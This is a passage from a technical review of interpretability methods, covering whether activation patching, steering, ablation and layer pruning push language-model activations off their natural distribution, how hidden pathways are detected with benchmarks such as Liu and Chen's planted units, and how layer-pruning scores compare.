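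People can't judge generated activations by eye, as they can generated images. Luo and colleagues therefore compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in mean and covariance. The table gives their results, including a baseline distance between two sets of real activations and a comparison with sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

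| Source of activations | Two real sets | Autoencoder reconstructions | Largest generative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 |

The generative prior had a lower Fréchet distance than the autoencoder on both models, even though it started from noise and the autoencoder started from real activations. Its distance was still more than twice the baseline on both models, although Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it could miss differences in finer structure. In a PCA plot for the 8B model, generated and real activations looked alike once the sampler used about 20 steps.

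Luo and colleagues also tested whether Llama 8B could use the prior's output. They mixed real activations with noise in equal parts, used the prior to restore them, and put the results back into Llama. This raised Llama's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. They suggest that the autoencoder's output is further off-manifold. The difference could also arise because a half-noised vector with 4,096 entries keeps more information about the original than the autoencoder's sparse features do.

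The same operation can move an altered activation back towards the natural range:

1. Standardise each coordinate using its natural mean and variance.
2. Mix the altered activation with noise, with $t=0.5$ in the main experiments.
3. Remove the noise in about 20 steps.
4. Undo the standardisation.

More noise lets the prior correct more, but preserves less of the intervention. Luo and colleagues applied this correction to steering in Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features. A language model graded the outputs, and the correction improved fluency at a given strength of the intended concept. This suggests that some steering failures come from off-manifold activations rather than a badly chosen feature.

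Projection is riskier after an ablation. If other coordinates are correlated with the removed direction, the prior may restore the missing information from them, and the experiment would no longer test what happens without that information. Measuring the removed feature again after projection would show whether this happened.

The prior could also be used to score an altered activation by how far it moves when the prior restores it, compared with how far held-out natural activations move. This score should detect unusual combinations of coordinates that a single Gaussian misses. But because the prior processes each token separately and doesn't receive the prompt, the score can't detect a natural activation in the wrong place. If the whole stream were resampled at one position, the new activation would score as ordinary, however badly it fit the sentence.

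### A reported check in practice

Few interpretability papers report how far their interventions move activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) do so in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where they asked Gemma 3 27B to state its confidence in an answer it had already given. They concluded that the model stores its confidence at the newline token just after the answer, because interventions there changed the stated confidence. The same interventions on the next token, a control, had no such effect.

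To test whether unfamiliar activations could explain the results, they compared original and altered activations at layer 25. They defined the natural range as the 5th to 95th percentile across pairs of activations from 3,000 trials. The table gives the results at the newline for mean ablation and for steering towards high or low confidence at two strengths.

| Intervention | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio |
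|---|---|---|
| Natural range | 0.998–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.999 and 0.999 | 0.96 and 1.04 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.992 and 0.994 | 0.91 and 1.10 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Kumaran and colleagues state that the shifts stayed within natural variability. This is true of the norm ratios and the weaker steering, but the cosines for the stronger steering are below the natural range. The gap looks small only because all the cosines are near 1. The lower end of the natural cosine range corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees, while the stronger steering turned the stream by 6.3 to 7.3 degrees. The stronger steering also fell outside the natural range at the control token.

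Mean ablation easily passes the pairwise cosine test, but it would in almost any case, because the mean is normally closer to each activation than two separate activations are to each other. A high cosine is therefore no evidence that the mean resembles a real activation. Subtracting the mean before calculating cosines would remove the large shared component and make the test more sensitive. Mahalanobis distances would also show whether the shifts followed directions of high or low variance.

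The control token provides better evidence than the natural range does. Interventions moved activations by similar amounts at the control token and the newline but changed the stated confidence only at the newline, so a shift of that size doesn't change confidence at every position. The comparison isn't conclusive, because later tokens may depend much less on the control token, and even a badly disturbed activation there would then have little effect.

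### Errors in estimating the natural range

Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the activations' covariance matrix, which in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 activations. Nadaf's experiments used about 695 pairs of responses per model, or roughly 1,390 responses. If each response contributes one activation, the distance is undefined without a correction such as reducing the dimensions by PCA or adding a small constant to every variance.

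Having just enough samples isn't safe either, because the estimated covariance then overfits them. Suppose a researcher fits a 100-dimensional Gaussian to 200 activations. Those activations will typically have a distance of about 10, compared with about 14 for new activations from the same distribution. A 95th-percentile cut-off taken from the fitting data would flag nearly all the new ones. Scoring held-out natural activations exposes this problem.

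**Outlier dimensions.** A few coordinates of the residual stream can have far higher variance than the rest, as Belrose and colleagues noticed in Pythia 12B. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 1,000 others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate then accounts for about 91% of the average squared distance between two activations. Nearest neighbours, earth mover's distance and PCA will mostly describe that coordinate and may miss a large disturbance in the others. Standardising each coordinate, as Luo and colleagues do before applying their prior, reduces the problem but doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. Mahalanobis distance does account for these correlations.

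**First-token activations.** The residual-stream vector at the first token often has a much larger norm than at any other token, so even a small share of first-token activations can inflate the estimated range. For example, if ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, first-token activations lie 50 units away, and 1% of the sample comes from first tokens, the pooled standard deviation is about 5. A shift of 5 at an ordinary token then counts as one standard deviation instead of five. Leaving first tokens out of the sample avoids this, but if the experiment alters them, they need their own reference set.

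**Mixed positions.** Pooling other positions causes a milder version of the same error, because the stream at a comma differs from the stream at a name. The pooled range includes both, so a comma's activation can fall within it even when it replaces a name's. A range estimated at a single position may be wrong for other positions. Vogels and colleagues estimate their distributions at the last token of the prompt but apply the cut-off at every position, including generated text. They warn that activations at answer tokens may be distributed differently from those at prompt tokens. The cut-off covers 95% of activations at the position where they fitted it, but could cover a very different share at others. Kumaran and colleagues handled this better by calculating a separate natural range for each of their two tokens.

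## Judging whether an off-distribution effect undermines the conclusion

An altered activation's distance from natural activations, whether large or small, doesn't show whether it makes later layers behave abnormally. Even a tiny shift can trigger computation that the model never uses on natural inputs, so finding out requires testing the later layers.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues start from the shifts that never change the output. For a function $\psi$ and a set of activations $X$, they define the behavioural null-space as

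$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for every } x\in X\}.$$

Usually $\psi$ is everything the model computes after the intervention. Divergence within the null-space of $\psi$ doesn't change its output, so it is harmless to many claims about the model. Divergence is pernicious if it produces the output through a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

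Both kinds can occur in a network with a two-dimensional input. Suppose the network computes

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-1)$$

and answers A if $s$ is positive and B otherwise. Natural class-A activations have $h_1=1$, natural class-B activations have $h_1=-1$, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1 in both classes. The second ReLU therefore never fires on natural inputs.

| | Original activation | Shift | New activation | Score before | Score after |
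|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(0,\ -50)$ | $(1,\ -49.5)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Pernicious | $(-1,\ 0.9)$ | $(0,\ 0.2)$ | $(-1,\ 1.1)$ | 0 | 1 |

The harmless shift is 250 times as long as the pernicious one, and the pernicious shift gives exactly the same score as a natural class-A input. A researcher therefore can't detect the problem from the length of the shift or from the output.

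Grant and colleagues work through a larger example with four inputs and three hidden units. They add the difference between the class averages to two class-B activations, and both are then classified as A. The whole score for one comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input, while the score for the other comes from a unit that some class-A inputs also activate. The same patch can therefore be pernicious on one prompt and not on another.

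They add that projecting the patched activations onto the natural class-A region removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But the projection moves both activations to the average of the two class-A activations, which this network doesn't classify as class A, so it would have removed the effect of a sound patch too.

A patch can also cause a "dormant behavioural change", which appears only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the patched network answers A until a context value exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. With natural activations, the network switches only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested the patch only at 0.5 would miss this difference.

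Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In the two-dimensional network, the shift of 0.2 supports the claim that changing $h_2$ can make the network answer A, but not the claim that the network normally recognises class A from $h_2$. The shift of −50 is harmless to claims about the answer, but it would mislead someone studying the inputs of the second unit. An engineer who skips a layer to save computation usually claims only that the shortened model performs well. For that claim, a hidden pathway that gives right answers is acceptable, but a dormant change that appears on untested prompts is not.

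Grant and colleagues also propose a practical test for cases where the null-space captures everything that counts as harmless. The test projects the altered activation onto a local PCA plane, takes the remainder $v$, and adds $v$ to a set of natural activations. If no output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, the test classes the divergence as harmless. The test can miss a pathway that needs both $v$ and the rest of the altered activation to activate.

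### The dispute over dormant pathways

Pernicious divergence was already the subject of a dispute about subspace patching, which copies only one direction of an activation from another prompt. For a unit vector $v$, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. For the patch to work, activations along $v$ must differ between the prompts, and changing them must affect the output. But $v$ can be the sum of two components that each meet only one of these conditions: a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between prompts but have no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, along which activations hardly vary on natural inputs but would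 affect the output if changed. Patching along $v$ then changes the activation along the dormant direction because the prompts differ along the disconnected one.

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals $x$. Suppose an experimenter patches from input 5 into input 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output | Distance from the natural line |
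|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit only | $(1,\ 0,\ 5)$ | 5 | 2.83 |
| Sum of the first and second units | $(3,\ 2,\ 1)$ | 5 | 2.45 |

Both patches make the network output 5. The third unit carries the signal in the intact network, so patching it is informative. The other patch works by setting the second unit to 2, although this unit is 0 on every natural input. Natural hidden values always have the form $(x,0,x)$, so both patches produce off-distribution values. The informative patch moves them further from the natural values than the other patch does.

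Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. Here the hypothesis was that the direction encodes which of the two names comes first. They trained one direction on the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task, and another on the residual stream after that layer.

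The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that doesn't affect the output and patched along the rest. In the residual stream, every direction is connected to some later component, so they instead kept the part that the three main name-copying heads can read through their queries.

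| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model, on average, prefers the other name. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons strengthens the original answer slightly. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the patch can't depend on anything this MLP learned.

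"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a trained direction in an MLP's activations could change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but patching all of the MLP's neurons had a negligible effect. The paper also showed that many small edits to the MLP's weights are nearly equivalent to patching a direction in this way, which may explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't appear to store.

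Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as facts about how networks distribute information across neurons. Natural inputs also vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable will usually have a disconnected part. In the toy network, removing that part from the third unit's direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this shortened vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the third unit's direction fails the test even though Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful.

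This calculation depends on leaving the vector shortened. If the vector is rescaled to unit length, as in the original code, the output becomes 5 and the discrepancy disappears, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction passes the rescaled test as well. The network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and every trained direction reduces to that one. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part has 768 dimensions.

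Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. On factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could pass that test without revealing anything general. The indirect-object task did use separate test data, and there Wu and colleagues interpret a 4.2% rate of changed answers as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a 50% fall in logit difference can mean a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is unrepresentative, because the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5. A 46.7% fall from 3.5 cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

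The two groups largely agree about the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP's neurons, and they also concluded that this MLP carries almost no information about name position. They are right that a disconnected part doesn't by itself discredit a direction. But the result of patching all the MLP's neurons supports Makelov and colleagues on the main point. If patching a direction changes the answer and patching the whole component doesn't, the unpatched component probably doesn't do what the first patch suggests. The component could instead contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible for every MLP where such directions appear.

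### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Neither side could check which patches worked through the model's true mechanism, because nobody knew what that mechanism was. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways of their own to GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They could then switch these pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

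They used two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Let $z(x)$ be the normalised input to a later MLP at the last token of prompt $x$. A planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot z(x)-b),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot z(x)$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit outputs zero on all those prompts, so the model's natural behaviour doesn't change. Each setup had 24 such units. Half used directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so an intervention could trigger them by pushing too far along a natural direction. The other half used directions in which natural inputs barely vary.

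The pathways came in four types:

- **Silent:** new units write directly to the residual stream.
- **Hijacked:** the units drive one existing neuron in the MLP.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron's value stays within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. They swapped whole activations, added mean differences at up to five times their normal strength, or patched directions from distributed alignment search. They ran each intervention both with the pathways on and with them off. A wrong-mechanism success is an intervention that produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on. A pathway-dominated intervention gets more than half of its decision margin from the pathways,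 whether or not it succeeds.

### Distance at the intervention site

Liu and Chen evaluated detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score genuine successes higher.

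Nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances at the intervention site had AUROCs of 0.21–0.46 on the gender task and 0.20–0.62 on the agreement task. Successes that depended on a planted pathway were therefore often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest this happens because a pathway lets a small shift change the answer, as in the two-dimensional example, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger shift.

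The low values are partly due to the choice of interventions, many of which deliberately overshot natural directions and could succeed at a great distance without a planted pathway. Reversing the score wouldn't make it a reliable detector, because it performed close to chance on the agreement task with Pythia.

The same two distance measures were more useful when unsuccessful interventions were included, scoring 0.53–0.84 at identifying pathway-dominated interventions. A large distance is therefore a reasonable warning that an intervention may have triggered something unusual, but a small distance doesn't show that a successful intervention avoided this.

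Mahalanobis distance and the null-space test from Grant and colleagues were inconsistent. The null-space test ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 among successes and did worst on in-range pathways.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose a test of the later layers instead, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution. It needs no labels:

1. Run natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile, separately for each answer.
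2. Apply the intervention and note the model's answer.
3. Apply it again, but force every later neuron into its natural range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
4. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

If $D$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $D_\Pi$ is the difference with the neurons clamped, then

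$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D-D_\Pi)\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\,|D(x)|}.$$

The denominator is the model's typical margin on natural prompts. If the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical margin is 3, then the contribution is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. This means the unusual activity added as much to the logit difference as the entire margin on a typical natural prompt. A shift that has no effect on later layers scores zero, however far it moves the activation.

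A stricter version clamps only neurons that are almost never active for that answer. It often missed pathways that used ordinary neurons. Another version first uses local PCA around similar recorded activations to move each layer's neurons towards natural combinations of values, and then clamps them. The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons outside their natural range.

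| Model and task | Local PCA distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Local projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
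| Pythia 6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scored 0.82–1.00 on visible pathways in every model. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check because the test detects exactly what these pathways do. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping switches it off, and this is nearly the same as their definition of the label. In Pythia 6.9B and Qwen, they clamped only every second later MLP but always included the one with the planted pathway. A researcher examining an ordinary model wouldn't know which layer to include.

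The scores also vary with the averaging method and the hardware. The table averages AUROCs over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, clamping scored only 0.68–0.77 on visible pathways in GPT-2's gender task. Repeating one configuration on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

In-range pathways are the harder and more realistic test, because checking neurons one at a time can't reveal an abnormal combination. Local projection helped on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but no detector was reliably better than chance on Qwen's gender task. Liu and Chen describe in-range pathways as an open problem.

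### Searches that find hidden pathways

Hidden pathways are a particular risk when an experimenter trains the intervention. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models that already contained visible pathways. On the gender task, 81–100% of the successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models. Training favors any direction that produces the right answer, so gradient descent finds a hidden pathway when one is easier to use than the natural mechanism.

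A restricted search excluded the 32 directions of greatest natural variation and the direction found in the unmodified model. With the main natural signal removed, the search should have mostly failed, but on the gender task with visible pathways it still changed 8–26% of answers, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. A high success rate in such a search is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism.

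Optimal ablation also carries some of this risk, as Li and Janson acknowledge, but its constant can't vary with the prompt, so it has less freedom than a learned patch. Zeroing a component, replacing its output with the mean, or skipping a layer involves no such search, so these operations can trigger a hidden pathway only by accident.

### What happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the indirect-object task for every model except Pythia 1.4B. They counted successes in which unusual activity supplied more than one typical natural margin. The share of such successes was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-activation swaps, mean differences and ordinary alignment search.

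The restricted search was also mostly reassuring. When it excluded only one high-variation direction and the usual learned direction in Pythia 6.9B, it changed 24–33% of answers on average, and none of those 2,232 successes crossed the threshold. The natural signal probably extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued, so the search could still find part of it.

Qwen was the exception. In the same kind of search, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task crossed the threshold, all at the last token. These interventions pushed normally active neurons outside their range rather than activating normally inactive ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and because clamping can overestimate a pathway's importance if later layers respond to the clamps.

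In a control on the planted models, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that worked through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through in-range ones. The low rates therefore suggest that the standard interventions do not depend on neurons outside their normal range in these tasks. The interventions might still depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values, which the test would almost never detect.

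### What carries over to layer skipping

Liu and Chen tested activation patching and learned subspace interventions but not layer skipping, and their test doesn't transfer to it directly. A patch usually has a target answer, so an experimenter can check whether the patch produced that answer in the right way. Layer skipping has no such target, and it changes the residual stream at every position. Hidden-Pathway Contribution clamps only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would also miss any pathway that runs through attention.

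The general method of correcting later activity and measuring the output again should still be useful. If skipping a layer raises the loss, and clamping later neurons to their natural ranges removes much of the increase, unfamiliar activity probably caused that part of the damage. If the skip leaves an answer unchanged but clamping then changes it, the shortened model may be reaching the answer in an unusual way.

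Self-repair makes both results harder to interpret. A later neuron may have to leave its usual range to compensate for the missing layer. Clamping would prevent that, and the added loss would then reflect the blocked compensation. Clamping can also create new unfamiliar combinations of activations. A sensible baseline is to clamp the unmodified model on held-out prompts, where the loss should hardly change.

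The finding about distance probably also applies to layer skipping, since it follows from how later layers respond to their input rather than from the kind of intervention. Skipping a layer can push a later unit past a threshold even if it changes the residual stream only slightly. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

### Comparing with a random shift of equal size

A simpler control needs no recorded ranges. If an intervention moves an activation from $h$ to $h'$, the experimenter draws a random unit vector $r$ and runs the model with

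$$h_{\mathrm{rand}}=h+\lVert h'-h\rVert\,r.$$

If adding a random vector to the residual stream changes the output about as much as the intervention does, the effect may come from disturbance in general rather than from anything specific to the component. For a skipped layer, the random vector should be as long as the layer's write and should be added with that write left in place. The model then keeps the layer's information but receives a disturbance as large as the one caused by skipping the layer.

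The same comparison works for sparse autoencoders. Luo and colleagues found that autoencoder reconstructions raised Llama 8B's loss, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the size or the direction of the error was responsible. If the error raised the loss far more than random vectors of the same length did, its direction would matter, perhaps because the autoencoder drops features that the model uses.

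A random vector is a weak control, though. In 4,096 dimensions, its component along any fixed direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so adding it barely changes a signal that occupies one direction. Natural activations vary mostly in a limited set of directions, and later layers are probably more sensitive to those. A fairer control is the difference between two natural activations, scaled to the same length. A random vector is also nearly perpendicular to the stream, so adding it slightly lengthens the stream, while skipping a layer may shorten it. Normalisation then rescales the two results by different factors.

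An intervention can have a clearly larger effect than the control and still be pernicious. In the two-dimensional example, a shift of 0.2 in a random direction triggers the second unit a third of the time. If the same stream had 1,000 dimensions, a random shift of that size would almost never trigger it. The pernicious shift would then look highly specific because it activates a particular pathway, even though the network never normally uses that pathway.

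### Stable regions

The effect of a random shift also depends on where the activation starts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolates between two prompts' residual streams just after the first layer and measures how the output changes. The stream appeared to divide into regions. A small step within a region hardly changed the output, but a step of similar size across a boundary could change it a lot.

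Models with random weights had no such regions. In OLMo 7B, the regions emerged during training and their boundaries sharpened. Larger models also had sharper boundaries. Dissimilar prompts occupied different regions, which suggests that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. The regions seemed much larger than the polytopes that earlier work studied, the small regions within which a network behaves as a linear function.

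Small shifts inside a region approximately meet the definition of behaviourally null divergence. A random shift may have no effect because it stays inside the starting region, while a patch of the same length crosses into another prompt's region. A patch that works as intended should cross over in this way, so a larger effect than the random control's is not evidence of a hidden pathway. Testing shifts of several lengths from many starting activations would show how close those activations are to the region boundaries.

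If similar regions exist in later layers, they could help explain why skipping a middle layer often changes so little. The evidence so far is preliminary and covers only the residual stream after the first layer.

### Keeping learned interventions close to natural activity

Two studies tried to prevent pernicious divergence by adding a penalty when they trained the intervention. Grant and colleagues used a counterfactual latent loss, which pulls the altered activation towards natural ones. If a patch should give an activation the properties "plural" and "past tense", the target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the average of natural activations that have both. The loss is

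$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert},$$

where $\hat h$ is the altered activation. They added a multiple of this to the usual training objective for Boundless distributed alignment search in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. At small weights, the earth mover's distance fell while the intervention stayed as accurate as before.

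They also tried a version that applies the loss only along the directions that carry the variables of interest. On a small synthetic network, training with this loss alone, rather than on the network's answers alone, reduced the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised accuracy slightly, from 99.7% to 99.9%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes. But the runs used different losses, which could have affected distance and accuracy separately.

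Using the method requires knowing which properties each activation has and having natural examples with the right combination. In the Llama experiment, the dataset contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues generated one for every intervention. Averaging several examples can also produce a target unlike any natural activation, for the same reasons as in mean ablation. Most importantly, the loss reduces distance in general, which Grant and colleagues say lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The planted-pathway results suggest that the remaining risk could be considerable, because many interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism already produced activations close to natural ones.

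Liu and Chen instead penalize MLP activity in later layers by how far it lies from the main directions of natural activity for the intended answer. They tested this penalty on GPT-2, and the table gives the results for the gender task with visible pathways.

| Search | Answers changed | Share of successes dominated by pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, no penalty | 94–98% | 98.5–100% |
| Unrestricted, with penalty | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
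| Restricted, no penalty | 34.5–66% | 100% |
| Restricted, with penalty | 17–41% | 92–100% |

When the search could still reach the natural mechanism, the penalty almost eliminated the problem and modestly reduced the success rate. When the restriction blocked that mechanism, the penalty made the search succeed less often, but nearly all the remaining successes still used planted pathways. A penalty can make the search favor a natural route over a hidden pathway only if a natural route is available.

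The experiment provides little evidence about in-range pathways. The unrestricted search didn't rely on them even without the penalty, so the penalty had nothing to correct. Once an experimenter trains an intervention to keep later activity looking natural, a low score on the same measure is no longer independent evidence that the mechanism is natural. In a benchmark, the experimenter can get that evidence by switching off a planted pathway, but there is no equivalent check for an ordinary model.

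## Repairing the shift in models with layers pruned out

Depth pruning deletes whole layers from a trained model, which is the same as skipping those layers on every input. The shorter model keeps the same design, so it runs faster on ordinary hardware without special code. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), deleting a quarter of the layers from several models made them about 1.3 times as fast, and deleting 37.5% made them about 1.55 times as fast. Pruning also saves memory during generation, because the model no longer stores attention keys and values for the deleted layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, deleting 8 of the 32 layers cut that storage from 128 to 96 kilobytes per token.

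The usual measure of quality is retained performance, the pruned model's average benchmark score as a percentage of the intact model's. This percentage can overstate how much ability the pruned model has kept, because guessing on multiple-choice questions also earns points. On one common set of eight benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averages 62.8% and random guessing would average about 34%, so a pruned model that only guessed at random would still have a retained performance of about 54%.

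### Scores for choosing the layers

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from 32, so researchers rely on scores that take little compute. Garcia's swap-based distances are one option, but three others are more common.

| Score | Formula | What the method removes |
|---|---|---|
| Block Influence (ShortGPT) | $1-\mathbb{E}\cos(h_l,h_{l+1})$ | The layers with the lowest scores, all at once |
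| Angular distance (Gromov and colleagues) | $\tfrac1\pi\,\mathbb{E}\arccos\big(\cos(h_s,h_{s+n})\big)$ | The block of $n$ neighbouring layers with the smallest angle |
| Perplexity after removal (SLEB) | Perplexity of the model without layer $l$ | The layer with the lowest score, then the next after scoring again |

Some papers, including *PRUNE & COMP* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), define Block Influence as the cosine similarity itself, so a high score marks a redundant layer. The first two scores need only one run of the intact model, but SLEB tests a new pruned model for every candidate layer, so removing 8 of 32 layers requires testing 228 models.

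Pruning by Block Influence or angular distance relies on the assumption that a layer is dispensable if its output resembles its input. If the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular write of length 10, the cosine between input and output is 0.995, so the layer looks redundant even though a later layer may read exactly the direction it wrote to. A write in the same direction as the stream doesn't change the cosine at all, however long it is.

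A separate team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, found that this approach can fail abruptly. When they used ShortGPT to remove 6 layers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model retained 84% of its performance. With 8 layers gone it retained 59%, not far above guessing. They suspected that the cosine fails because it ignores the size of a layer's change, so their score adds a term for size:

$$I_l=\alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(D_l)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-\mathbb{E}\cos(h_l,h_{l+1})}{2},\qquad D_l=\mathbb{E}\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert^2.$$

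The sigmoid maps $D_l$ to a value below 1. A second version of the score uses the average absolute change per coordinate, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The weight $\alpha$ was set by pruning the model with different values of $\alpha$ and comparing perplexity on 100 samples of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

With 8 layers removed, Llama 3.1 8B retained 78% under SimDiff. With 12 removed from Mistral 7B, the second version gave a perplexity of 47.7, against 1,833 for ShortGPT. The first version clearly collapsed too, reaching 1,130.8, although the paper describes it as stable. The sigmoid may be partly responsible, because it exceeds 0.9999 once $D_l$ passes about 10 and then barely distinguishes a large write from a very large one.

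Other comparisons in the paper are less convincing. In SimDiff's main result, Llama 2 7B retained 91.4% of its performance with a quarter of its layers removed, against 88.5% with ShortGPT. That lead comes entirely from one pronoun test, on which the pruned model scored 60.6% and the intact model 37.5%. Without that test, SimDiff retained 85.6% and ShortGPT 87.7%. The paper also reports a perplexity of 123,628 for SLEB on Mistral, nearly 5,000 times ShortGPT's. SLEB chooses each layer to remove so as to keep perplexity low, so this figure looks like the result of a fault in the test setup.

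Measuring the size of a layer's write as well doesn't fully answer the objection to cosine similarity, because later layers may not use a large write and may depend on a small one. Perplexity after removing the layer does reflect the effect on later layers, but it can't separate the loss of that layer's computation from the effect of giving later layers unfamiliar input.

### The mismatch at the cut

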